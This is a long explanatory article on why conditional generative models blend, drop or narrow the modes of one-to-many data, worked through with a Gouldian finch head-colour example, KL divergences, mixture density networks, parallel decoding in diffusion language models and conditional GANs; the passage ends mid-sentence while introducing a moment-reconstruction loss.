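# Why conditional generative models average over one-to-many data, and how variety within a class can be kept

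## What one-to-many data is and what averaging means

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new outputs, such as images, for a given input, called the *condition*. The condition can be a class label, a caption, a black-and-white photograph to colour or a blurred picture to sharpen. The model learns from pairs, each containing a condition and one output that went with it. Image generators that work from a written prompt are the best-known example.

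In nearly all of these tasks, one condition goes with many valid outputs. Training data in which one condition appears with many different outputs is called *one-to-many*. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025) uses the example of a request for an image of a dog. No single dog picture is the best one, so the text asks how probable a picture is instead of how good it is, and treats generation as drawing at random from a probability distribution. When a condition c is given, this is the *conditional distribution* p(x|c), which describes how probable each output x is given c.

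Colouring shows why the openness is often unavoidable. Turning a colour photograph grey sends many colours to the same shade of grey, so the way back has many answers. The textbook chapter *Conditional Generative Models* uses a T-shirt that comes in teal or pink, with equal probability, and looks the same in grey either way. Captions leave even more open. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, take the prompt "An image of an apple" and list colour as something that ought to vary. (There is a difference here that the mathematics ignores. The photographed shirt did have one true colour, which the grey picture lost. No particular apple ever stood behind the prompt.)

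Models fail on such data in quite different ways. A colouring model may return a grey shirt, a blend of teal and pink that matches neither. A current text-to-image model is more likely to return a crisp, convincing apple, and then nearly the same apple again. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) report in *Breaking the Lock-in* that recent models often give overly similar samples for a fixed prompt despite their high visual quality. Only the grey shirt is an average, though people describe both failures as "averaging".

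### A bird with two head colours

The Gouldian finch, a small Australian songbird, is a convenient test case. Hofmann and Mettke-Hofmann (2024), in *Watch out! High vigilance at small waterholes when alone in open trees*, put the wild population at 70% black-headed and 30% red-headed, with yellow heads under 1%. The two common forms live side by side without a blended form. Kim, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Genetics and evidence for balancing selection of a sex-linked colour polymorphism*, explain that the gene version for red is dominant, so a male with one red and one black copy has a red head.

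Take "a Gouldian finch" as the condition, ignore the yellow birds, and boil each picture down to a single number x, with black heads near +1 and red heads near −1. Small differences of shade and light spread each group around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. The conditional distribution is then

$$p(x\mid c)=0.7\,\mathcal N(x;\,1,\,0.1^2)+0.3\,\mathcal N(x;\,-1,\,0.1^2),$$

where $\mathcal N(x;\,m,\,s^2)$ is a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s. Each of the two clusters is a *mode*, a region where valid outputs gather. The average of all outputs for the condition is the *class mean*, here 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. That is six standard deviations from the nearer cluster. About two birds in ten million would fall between 0.3 and 0.5.

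How much the outputs for one condition differ from each other is the *within-class variability*. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the class mean, and it splits exactly into two parts. One comes from the distance of the modes from the class mean:

$$0.7\,(1-0.4)^2+0.3\,(-1-0.4)^2=0.252+0.588=0.84.$$

The other is the variance within the modes, 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.85, and head colour accounts for almost 99% of it. A model can therefore lose nearly all the small variation among black-headed birds while barely changing the total.

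### Squared error, likelihood and sampling

*Squared error* is the squared distance between a prediction and its target. If a model must give one fixed answer per condition and is trained to minimise squared error, its best answer is the class mean. For the finch, the mean is 0.4, which matches no possible bird. Its average squared error is still only 0.85, compared with 1.21 for +1, which is a realistic black-headed bird.

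Changing the error measure changes the answer but doesn't solve the problem. In *Inversion by Direct Iteration*, a paper on restoring damaged images, Delbracio and Milanfar (2023) note that absolute error replaces the mean with another summary, such as the median. The median finch lies at about 0.94, well inside the black-headed cluster, so the model would always draw a black head instead of a blend, and would still never draw a red one.

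*Likelihood* scores a whole distribution instead of a single answer. It is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that a model gives to the training examples, and *maximum likelihood* training picks the parameters that make it highest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this training carries an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to a region where data exist. If a model of finches gives red heads zero probability, one red-headed training picture makes the likelihood of the whole training set zero. The penalty for putting some probability in the empty region around 0.4 is much milder. Probabilities must sum to one, so doing this leaves less probability for the clusters.

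*Sampling* means drawing outputs at random in proportion to their probability under the model. Ten draws from a correct model of the finch would give about seven valid birds with black heads and three with red ones. The average of their numerical values would be near 0.4, although no single draw would have a value near that.

### Three failures under one word

*Mode averaging* is a failure in which outputs lie between modes and may match no valid output. *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021) gives the example of a shoe picture that is made grey and then noisy. The restoration with the lowest expected squared error averages over all possible colourings, so the shoe is grey. Sampling from the conditional distribution given the same damaged picture produces several different, plausible shoes.

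In *mode dropping*, the model leaves out some modes, but its remaining outputs are valid. In *concentration*, the model keeps a mode but gives it less spread around its centre than the data has. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) illustrates both with handwritten digits. In one case, the model never produces some of the digits. In the other, it produces all of them, but each in only a few writing styles.

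For the finch, the failures leave different traces in the mean and in the two parts of the variance:

| Outputs for "a Gouldian finch" | Mean | Variance between modes | Variance within modes | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Mode averaging: always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode dropping: black heads only, spread 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Concentration: 70% black, 30% red, spread 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.0004 | 0.8404 |

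The model that averages gets the mean exactly right. The concentrated model also gets the mean right and keeps about 99% of the total variance, although it has lost 96% of the variance inside each mode. Checking only the mean and total variance would miss that loss.

Mode averaging can still produce varied outputs. *Position* (2025), a critique of the metrics for generated data, includes a test that compares two separate clusters of real data with a single broad cluster covering both. In the finch example, a bell curve with mean 0.4 and variance 0.85 would cover both clusters in the same way. It would match the data's mean and total variance, and its outputs would vary widely, but about seven in ten would depict birds that do not exist, because they would lie more than 0.3 (three of the clusters' own standard deviations) from both cluster centres.

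The whole output has to be valid, because it can be a blend even when each of its parts is valid. *Conditional Generative Models* considers a model that chooses the colour of each pixel of the T-shirt separately. When the model gives teal and pink nearly equal probability, its estimate may vary between 49% and 51% teal from one pixel to the next, and the shirt comes out as a patchwork of the two colours. Every pixel has a colour that some real shirt has, but the shirt as a whole still falls between the modes.

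Papers use the term "mode collapse" for several of these failures. *Position* uses it for its broad single cluster. *EBGAN-MDN* (2025), a paper on imitating behaviour from examples with several right answers, uses it for outputs that come from only some of the modes, and calls outputs that fall between modes "mode averaging". In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), "mode collapse" means a loss of variance within the modes, which is concentration. A reader therefore has to look at a paper's outputs to tell which failure the term refers to.

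The confusion matters in practice because a fix for one failure may not fix another. The shoe comes out grey because the model is trained to predict one answer where there are several. More training pictures would not help, since the average of all colourings is grey however precisely the model estimates it. The model has to represent a distribution and sample from it.

Mode dropping can happen even in a model that samples its outputs. The standard example is the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gui, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to one common form of the generator's training objective. Assuming an ideal discriminator, this objective contains a term that penalises the generator heavily for producing implausible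 pictures but only slightly for failing to produce plausible ones. Likelihood training weights these two errors in roughly the opposite way. The term therefore pushes the generator towards repeating a narrow set of good pictures rather than blending them.

Concentration can remain even when every mode is present. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes it arising in a GAN when distinct regions of the random input lead to the same or nearly the same output. The paper reports that dropping and concentration respond to different forms of regularisation, meaning extra terms that steer training. A method that restores the missing red heads may therefore leave them all looking alike.

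One difficulty with this scheme is deciding what counts as a mode. The digit example treats each of the ten digits as one mode, but *Multimodal Image Synthesis with Conditional Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2020) counts every plausible output image as a mode, so by its definition a lost writing style is a dropped mode. The question does not arise in the finch example because the clusters lie twenty standard deviations apart. Real photographs of apples probably do not form such distinct clusters, so the line between dropping and concentration depends partly on how finely one divides them into modes. Mode averaging is easier to recognise because the outputs themselves are wrong.

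### "Regression to the mean"

Papers on image restoration often call the blurry result "regression to the mean". Delbracio and Milanfar use the phrase for a restored image that is the weighted average of all plausible originals and has lost their details. Their toy example has only four valid points. A one-step prediction from a noisy observation is always a weighted average of the four, while their method takes many small steps and ends at one of them.

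The phrase is much older and originally meant something else. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Galton studied 928 adult children and their parents in Victorian Britain. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, and called the average of each couple's heights the "mid-parent". The children of unusually tall or short couples deviated from the general average, 68¼ inches, by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, on average. A couple three inches above the general average would have children about two inches above it, at 70¼ inches.

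But that was only their average. Galton found that half of the children of similar mid-parents differed from their own group's average by less than 1.5 inches, and so the other half differed by more. In the population as a whole the corresponding figure was 1.7 inches. For bell-shaped data the squares of these figures are in proportion to the variances, so about 78% of the variance in height remained among children whose parents were equally tall. (The rule also runs backwards. A man's mid-parent deviated on average only one-third as much as he did, so nothing was squeezing each generation towards the middle.)

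Galton's regression is a property of the data, so a good model of height should reproduce it, including the spread, whereas the regression that image researchers describe is a fault in a method. Applied to Galton's families, the faulty method would give every couple at 71¼ inches a child of exactly 70¼ inches and would discard the 78%. The two senses also involve different means. Galton's children lie closer to the mean of the whole population, while the blurred image is the mean of the outputs for its own condition. These means coincide only when the condition carries no information. Delbracio and Milanfar point out that when the input is completely obscured, the prediction with the least squared error is the average of all the data.

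The loose sense fits mode averaging, where a finch model outputs 0.4, but not the other two failures. A model that has dropped the red heads produces outputs around +1, away from the class mean. A concentrated model generates each bird closer to the centre of its own cluster and leaves the region around 0.4 as empty as it is in the data.

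## Why maximum likelihood can return the average

A finch model that outputs 0.4 for every request has done exactly what it was trained to do, if it was trained to minimise squared error. Minimising squared error is a form of maximum likelihood, so it seems odd at first that it can return the average, because likelihood heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the data. The explanation lies in which distributions the model can represent.

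### The best single answer

Let a be the one value that the model outputs for the condition, and let m be the class mean. Write the error x − a as (x − m) + (m − a), square it and average over the data. The cross term drops out because x − m averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\big[(x-a)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(x)+(a-m)^2 .$$

The model has no influence on the variance. It controls only the second term, which is zero when a equals the class mean. This accounts for the finch's earlier figures of 0.85 for the guess 0.4 and 1.21 (0.85 + 0.6²) for the guess +1. The guess −1, a perfectly good red-headed bird, costs 0.85 + 1.4² = 2.81. (Even a random draw from the correct distribution costs 1.70, twice as much as the blend.)

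*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives the same split for a neural network whose output can be any function of the condition. With unlimited data, the best such network outputs the average target for each condition. This flexibility doesn't help with one-to-many data, because the network still gives only one output per condition.

For absolute error, the best guess is the median. Moving a guess a small distance δ to the right puts it δ further from every data point on its left and δ closer to every point on its right. This lowers the average error as long as more data lie on the right than on the left, so the best guess has half the data on each side. In the finch example, the red-headed birds supply the lowest 30% of the data. The other 20% needed to reach half must come from the lower end of the black-headed cluster, and makes up 0.2/0.7 = 28.6% of that cluster. That point of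 a bell curve lies 0.57 standard deviations below the centre, so the median is 1 − 0.057, or about 0.94. Its average absolute error is 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the blend.

The median works well here only because black heads are in the majority. If the two forms were equally common, every guess in the gap between the clusters would have the same average absolute error of 1, so no guess would beat 0. Images add another problem. Their absolute error is usually summed over pixels, so minimizing it gives the median of each pixel separately. Suppose three equally likely pictures each show one white dot on black, each in a different place. Every pixel is black in at least two of them, so the median picture is completely black, although no valid picture is.

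### The two losses as likelihoods

Maximum likelihood needs a distribution to score, so let the model's output a be the centre of a bell curve of fixed width s. The negative logarithm of its density is

$$-\log \mathcal N(x;a,s^2)=\frac{(x-a)^2}{2s^2}+\log s+\tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on a. Maximizing the probability of the data therefore minimizes the squared error, whatever the value of s. With the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it minimizes the absolute error instead. The Laplace density is $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x-a|/b}$, where b sets the width, and its negative logarithm is |x − a|/b plus a constant. The textbook *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) applies the same correspondence to recovering a quantity from noisy measurements, where Gaussian noise leads to a squared-error term and a Laplace assumption about the unknown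 quantity leads to an absolute-value term.

Anyone who trains a network on squared error is thus fitting one bell curve per condition by maximum likelihood, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Bishop is careful about what this implies. The method does not require the data to be Gaussian, but it cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and variance. The two clusters of finches and a single broad cluster around 0.4 are the same thing as far as squared error is concerned. (The same reasoning covers the squared-error or absolute-error terms that some GANs add to their training.)

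### Fitting the width as well

The width of the bell curve could be fitted too, so that the curve is wide when the output is uncertain. Bishop also worked out this case and showed that the best s² is the average squared error that remains after fitting the centre. For the finch, this gives a centre of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √0.85 ≈ 0.92.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, helps to explain this result. It measures the mismatch between two distributions, and the order of the two matters. With p for the data and q for the model, the two directions are

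$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x)-\log q(x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\log q(x)-\log p(x)\big].$$

The first, *forward KL*, averages over the data, and the second, *reverse KL*, averages over the model's own outputs. Both are zero only if p and q are the same. In forward KL, the term with log p does not involve the model, and the remaining term is the average negative log-likelihood. Maximising likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimising forward KL, as *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) sets out for a family of generative models trained this way.

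*Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* proves that, in any number of dimensions, the single Gaussian that minimises forward KL is unique and has the mean and covariance of the data. As a result, about 57% of the finch model's samples fall between −0.8 and 0.8, where only 2.3% of the data lie. The model's density peaks at 0.4, a value that no real bird has. The density there is 0.43, compared with 0.35 at the centre of the black-headed cluster and 0.14 at the centre of the red-headed one.

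Reverse KL has a different weakness. It averages over the model's outputs, so a region where the model produces nothing contributes nothing, however much data the region holds. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, shows that if clusters do not overlap and the model must equal one of them, its reverse KL is exactly −log of that cluster's weight. This is −log 0.7 = 0.36 for black heads and −log 0.3 = 1.20 for red heads, so the best choice is to produce only black-headed birds. But training may not find the best choice. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) considers one Gaussian fitted to two equal clusters and finds a separate local minimum of reverse KL near each. A finch model that begins training close to the red heads could end there.

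The next table gives both measures for the finch, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm):

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One broad bell curve: mean 0.4, spread 0.92 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Black-headed cluster only, spread 0.1 | 59 | 0.36 |
| Red-headed cluster only, spread 0.1 | 139 | 1.2 |
| Both clusters in the right proportions | 0 | 0 |

Forward KL is 59 for the black-only model because that model gives red-headed birds a density of practically zero. Reverse KL is 18 for the broad curve because most of that curve's outputs lie where there are practically no data. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* calls forward KL "mean-seeking" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", and these labels fit for a single bell curve.

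Replacing forward KL with reverse KL exchanges mode averaging for mode dropping. It also isn't always possible, because computing reverse KL requires the value of log p at the model's own outputs, which a collection of photographs doesn't provide. Reverse KL is practical when there is a formula for the target distribution or a trained teacher model to stand in for the data, as in *CoDMD*.

### Likelihood with a more flexible family

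The bottom row of the table is important for identifying the cause of the averaging. If the model can represent both clusters, the correct distribution scores better than the broad curve in both directions of the divergence. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out that the two directions typically favour different solutions only when the model family is not expressive enough.

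The same paper gives a formula that shows how likelihood removes a blend when the model family allows it. If the finch's colour axis is divided into narrow bins, the model can give each bin a score, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the scores using the gradient of forward KL, which for each bin is q − p, the model's probability minus the data's. In the bins around 0.4, q is above p, so training lowers their scores. It raises the scores of red-headed bins that have too little probability. The changes stop only when q equals p in every bin, and then 30% of the samples have red heads and almost none are blends.

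People often call forward KL "mode-covering", but covering two modes produces a blend only if the model can't reach both without also filling the space between them. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) repeats a suggestion that this "mean matching" may be why models trained by maximum likelihood produced poor images. That is plausible for models whose output is a single bell curve around a predicted image, but it can't be true of maximum likelihood in general.

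### Bishop's mixture density network

Bishop's report was an early and very clear statement of this diagnosis, and it came with a remedy. He kept maximum likelihood and changed the family, replacing the single bell curve with a weighted sum of several:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(c)\,\mathcal N\big(x;\,\mu_k(c),\,\sigma_k(c)^2\big).$$

A neural network reads the condition c and outputs the mixture's weights α, centres μ and widths σ. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one, and an exponential keeps the widths positive. Bishop called this combination a *mixture density network*. The finch example needs two components, and so six numbers: weights of 0.7 and 0.3, centres at +1 and −1, and two widths of 0.1. To generate a bird, one picks a component at random according to the weights and then draws from that component's bell curve. The weighted average of the centres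 still gives the blend, which is the least-squares answer.

His first test used a curve that is easy to follow in one direction only. He generated 1,000 points from

$$v=u+0.3\sin(2\pi u)+\text{noise},$$

with u spaced evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each u leads to a single v apart from the noise, and an ordinary network with five hidden units, trained on squared error, fitted this direction very well. Then he swapped input and output on the same data. For v near 0.5 there are three separate branches of u that could have produced it. The least-squares network now did badly, even with 20 hidden units and after careful tuning.

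At v = 0.35, for example, u can lie between about 0.09 and 0.18, or between about 0.56 and 0.75. The average over both ranges is 0.49, which is in the gap between them. (At v = 0.5 the average is a valid answer, but only because it happens to land on the middle branch.) A mixture density network with three components recovered all the branches. Its weights changed with the input, so that one component dominated where there was only one solution and all three had comparable weights in the middle.

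The second test was to find joint angles that put the hand of a two-link robot arm at a given position. The hand can reach many positions with the elbow bent either up or down. Averaging the two sets of angles gives a straight arm, with the hand at the outer edge of its range. Bishop's least-squares network produced this average, and its root-mean-square distance from the target was 0.0578, for an arm of total length 1. For the mixture network, with two components, the distance was 0.0053.

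The method doesn't specify how many components to use. Bishop advised using at least as many as there are branches, and in his preliminary experiments a few too many did no significant harm. This advice is hard to follow for images. A picture of ten Gouldian finches, each with a black or a red head independently of the others, can have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 colour combinations, and a mixture of simple bell curves needs a component for each. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) notes more generally that a mixture of single-peaked components gets more modes only by adding components, which restricts it to fairly simple distributions with few dimensions.

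Training is a second difficulty, because it may never reach the right answer even when the model family contains it. Suppose the two components of the finch model start in the same place. Each then gets the same share of the credit for every photograph, both receive the same corrections, and both settle at mean 0.4 with a spread of 0.92. The model's formula doesn't force this outcome, but the likelihood is nearly flat around it, so small differences between the components grow only slowly.

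Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, describe mixture density networks in which one component covers several modes, and illustrate this with two Gaussian clusters in the plane. In ordinary training, the correction to a component's centre shrinks when the component is wide or when the model gives it a low probability of having produced the example. Their method multiplies the correction by the component's variance divided by its weight, which makes wide components and rarely used ones move faster. They report convergence up to ten times as fast, with almost no extra computation, and success on high-dimensional data where plain likelihood training failed.

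Earlier attempts had been less successful. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019), a paper on predicting several possible futures, found that mixture density networks lost modes even with special regularisation. *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions* (Nguyen, Lou and colleagues, 2018) describes the same tendency in high-dimensional data such as images, where the missing modes were needed to tell a rare but normal picture from a defective one.

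The method is still competitive when the output has few dimensions. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, recommend it for scientific problems with up to about 20 output numbers and fewer than 10,000 training examples. In their tests it equalled or beat a modern flow-based generator when data were scarce. In one of these tests, an object could end up at any of three gravitational attractors, and the network used one component for each. They argue that the model needs few examples to get the proportions right because a single example from a rare mode directly changes that mode's weight. According to the theory they cite, the number of examples needed grows with the number of components and with the square of the number of dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the squared term more than 20,000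 times larger than it is for 20 dimensions.

### Predicting each pixel separately

Most image models have avoided mixtures over whole pictures. The cheapest alternative is to give every pixel its own distribution and multiply them together:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid c).$$

Such a model can be arbitrarily flexible about each pixel, but it cannot represent one pixel's value as depending on another's. This is why the T-shirt had patches of both teal and pink.

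The finch's head can be divided into two patches that always match, both black in 70% of photographs and both red in 30%. A model that assigns each patch the correct probabilities but draws the patches independently produces an all-black head 49% of the time, an all-red head 9% of the time and a two-coloured head 42% of the time. The error grows quickly with the number of patches, and with ten, fewer than 3% of heads have a single colour. Using the most probable colour for each patch instead of drawing at random makes every head black, which replaces mode averaging with mode dropping.

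In *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution*, Dahl, Norouzi and Shlens (2017) built a test that isolates this effect. They placed each digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at random in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a larger image, so no training picture had digits in both corners. They then trained three kinds of model on these images.

The first was a ten-layer network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on squared error. It produced a blurry digit in both corners, as expected from the derivation, because a pixel that is white in half the pictures gets half the brightness. The second predicted a separate probability for each possible value of each pixel instead of a single brightness value. Its pictures were sharper but still blended the two positions. The calculation is the same as for the finch's head, with more patches. If a digit has 50 white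 pixels and each candidate pixel in the two corners has a one-half probability of being white, fewer than one draw in 10²⁹ would show a complete digit in one corner and nothing in the other.

The third model was a PixelCNN, a network that generates pixels in a fixed order and takes the earlier ones into account. It put the digit in one corner or the other, and never in both. It rests on the chain rule of probability,

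$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which holds for every distribution and so rules nothing out. At the first uncertain pixel the model draws a value at random. If it is a white pixel in the top-left corner, the later predictions take that into account, and the probability of a digit in the other corner falls to almost nothing. Likelihood was the training objective here as well. The second and third models both assign categorical probabilities to pixel values, and the comparison between them supports the view that the independence of the pixels, and not the likelihood, caused the blend.

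Dahl and colleagues then applied the sequential approach to photographs, for example enlarging faces from 8 × 8 pixels to 32 × 32. In their best result on any set of pictures, people took the output for a real photograph 27.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. But in early experiments, the small picture had little effect on the model's output, because the neighbouring pixels it had already generated were better predictors of the next one. They corrected this by adding a second loss term, which trained the part of the network that processes the small picture to predict the pixels by itself. Generating one pixel at a time is also slow, which is the main reason people keep returning to independent predictions.

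### Drawing several tokens at once

Language models and some image generators work with *tokens*, which are items from a fixed list, such as pieces of words or codes for small patches of an image. The model assigns a probability to each item and then draws one. Averaging does not arise in the same way, because the list has no item halfway between "cat" and "dog".

Bishop had already noted that classification is different. If we code black heads as 1 and red heads as 0 and train on squared error, the output is the average, 0.7. This is the probability of a black head, so it describes the distribution of head colours completely. We can use it to draw a valid bird, whereas averaging the colours themselves produces a bird that doesn't exist.

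This works for one token but fails when a model draws several at once, independently of each other. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, called this the "multimodality problem". They wanted a translation system that outputs all the words of a sentence at once, and compared a naive version to a panel of translators who each supply one word without consulting the others. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. A model that draws the two words independently can also produce "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön", and will do so half the time if the two correct translations are equally common.

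They tried two main remedies. The first was a latent variable, a random choice made before the words are generated, which is meant to settle which valid translation to produce. For this variable they used the number of German words that each English word produces. With the original training data, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) by about four points, but it could not separate the two ways of saying thank you, which have the same word counts. The second was to retrain on the output of an ordinary word-by-word translation model, which always translates the same sentence in the same way. This raised the score by about five points.

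The second remedy removes the one-to-many data. The student model's new training set contains only one translation of each sentence, so the model no longer has to represent several. This may be acceptable for translation, since most users want a single good sentence. In image generation it would mean deleting the red-headed finches from the photographs. Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned with several additional terms, including a reverse KL term chosen because it favours sharply peaked outputs, and gained roughly another 1.5 points. The final system still scored 2 to 5 points below its teacher in most comparisons. It also tended to repeat words, as expected when neighbouring positions choose their words independently.

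The problem has come back with *diffusion language models*, which start from a text made up of blanks and fill in several of them at each step. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, use the example of "New City", a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City". They prove that if a model fills a group of blanks independently, its forward KL from the data cannot fall below a quantity called the *total correlation*, even if the model is ideal. The total correlation is the sum of the separate uncertainties of the tokens minus their joint uncertainty. For the two-patch finch head it is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.61 = 0.61 nats. It would be zero if the patches really were independent. A lemma in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the two sources of error in one parallel step:

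$$\text{forward KL}=\text{total correlation}+\text{sum of the errors in the individual tokens}.$$

Better training reduces the second term and leaves the first untouched.

Kang and colleagues measured the effect with tasks on short lists. In *Shuffle*, the model must return the items in a random order, which is trivial for a person. An ideal model always succeeds if it fills in one position at a time. With ten items, it succeeds 25% of the time if it fills two positions per step, and about once in 2,800 attempts if it fills all ten at once, because positions filled in the same step can receive the same item. Tests of LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion language model that they fine-tuned on the tasks, confirmed the formulas behind these rates.

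Taking the most probable token does not avoid this problem, as a task called *Replace Random* shows. The model must replace exactly one item in a list, chosen at random, with the letter F. In a list of ten, each position should stay unchanged with probability 0.9. A model that takes the most probable token at every position therefore returns the original list, which is never a correct answer, just like the black picture without a dot. The model is also 90% confident at every position, so a rule that fills in all blanks above, say, 80% confidence produces the whole wrong list in one step.

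The number of valid answers mattered more than how hard the task looked. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, was nearly perfect at reversing a list, which has one right answer, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the lists grew. For ordinary language models, which write one token after another, shuffling was easier than reversing. Fine-tuning LLaDA 1.5 on tasks about queues of customers brought its accuracy close to 100% when it filled one blank at a time. When it filled several blanks per step, it kept that accuracy if the task specified which customer to replace, but lost it if the choice was left open. This is good evidence against the idea that the models only need more training. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the limitation comes from the form of the output rather than the capacity of the network.

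The safest response is to fill in blanks together only when they have little effect on each other, but this gives up much of the speed. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead feeds provisional, "soft" tokens back into the model, so that the prediction at each position can depend on what is likely at the others. Its example is a title that comes out as "Harry Wars". If the right answers are "Harry Potter" with probability 40% and "Star Wars" and "Clone Wars" with 30% each, "Harry" is the most probable first word, at 40%, and "Wars" the most probable second word, at 60%. Independent prediction therefore gives "Harry Wars" a probability of 24%, more than it gives any of the real titles. With soft tokens, probability moves back towards "Harry Potter".

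## Why models given random noise often ignore it

A network can produce a distribution of outputs without a formula for that distribution's density. It takes random numbers z and the condition c and computes an output G(c, z), so each new draw of z can give a different picture. For the finch, z could be a single number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the network would make the head black when z is below 0.7 and red otherwise. With ten such numbers, it could produce all 1,024 colour combinations in a picture of ten finches, whereas a mixture of bell curves would need 1,024 components. Such an input is a *latent variable*, like the word counts that Gu and colleagues used in translation.

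The network doesn't have to use the noise z. It can multiply z by zero, and training often leads to something close to that, so the network produces almost the same picture for every draw of z.

### Squared error with a random output

Suppose training draws fresh noise for every photograph x and minimises the squared error between x and the output y = G(c, z). The noise has no connection with the photograph, so for a given condition x and y are independent, and the expected error splits into three parts:

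$$\mathbb E\big[(x-y)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(x)+\big(\mathbb E[y]-m\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y).$$

The variance of the data and the squared distance from the class mean m also appear in the error for a single fixed answer. The variance of the output is new, and it only adds to the error. *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation* (Lee, Ha and Kim, 2019) used this decomposition to explain why image generators discard their noise. A perfect finch generator has an error of 0.85 + 0 + 0.85 = 1.70. If every output moves halfway towards 0.4, the error falls to 1.06, and when they all reach 0.4 it is 0.85. Because the error falls steadily as the noise loses its influence, gradient descent can move smoothly towards the blend.

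For any fixed value of z, the network gives one answer to all the photographs that share the condition. Under squared error, the best single answer is the class mean, whatever the value of z. *ESP* (Makabe, Kim and Matsushita, 2026), a paper on robot control, proves this for outputs of any dimension. Under absolute error, the best answer for every z is the median, 0.94.

### Conditional GANs with a reconstruction term

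In a conditional GAN, the discriminator sees the condition as well as the picture. Adversarial training is unstable, so developers commonly added a *reconstruction term*, the squared or absolute error between the output and the real picture:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}.$$

The GAN term is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as the data, which for the finch means a variance of 0.85, while squared error is lowest when the variance is zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that no generator can minimize both if the condition allows more than one output, and that it is hard to predict where training will end up.

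In the finch example, the model will probably draw only black heads. A discriminator easily detects a blended head, because no real photograph has one. A run of black heads is harder to detect, since each picture is realistic by itself. Always drawing black heads has a squared error of 1.22, compared with 1.70 for the correct mixture, so the reconstruction term favours leaving out the red ones. A reconstruction loss that would produce averages by itself can therefore lead to mode dropping when the discriminator's loss rules the averages out.

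Lee and colleagues tested combinations of losses on Pix2Pix, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another. They added a noise input and trained the model to produce Cityscapes street photographs from maps that label each pixel as road, car and so on. They then drew four samples per map. With the GAN loss alone, training was too unstable to give realistic pictures. With absolute error alone, the pictures were close to the real photograph but far from realistic. Combining the two losses gave attractive pictures, but the four samples for each map were almost identical. Pix2Pix's developers had reported the same lack of variety without knowing the cause, and other groups had found that their models worked better without noise.

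The reconstruction term may not be the only cause, so removing it does not guarantee variety. *Multimodal Image Synthesis with Conditional Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that each label map comes with only one photograph, and that a conditional GAN's objective pushes every output for that map towards that photograph.

The problem still occurs. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026) describes a GAN that generates pictures of bacterial colonies from DNA sequences. It produced black images when trained with the adversarial loss alone. Adding a reconstruction term fixed that, but the generator then produced the same "average colony" for every strain and antibiotic, ignoring even the condition. Giving the discriminator the condition restored the differences between classes, but this is little evidence of variety within a class.

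### Comparing averages instead of pictures

Lee and colleagues kept the stabilising effect of the reconstruction term but applied it to a summary of several outputs. For each condition, the generator makes K outputs y₁, …, y_K from different noise. Their *moment reconstruction* loss compares the real picture with the mean μ̃ of these outputs and, in a fuller version, also uses their variance σ̃²:

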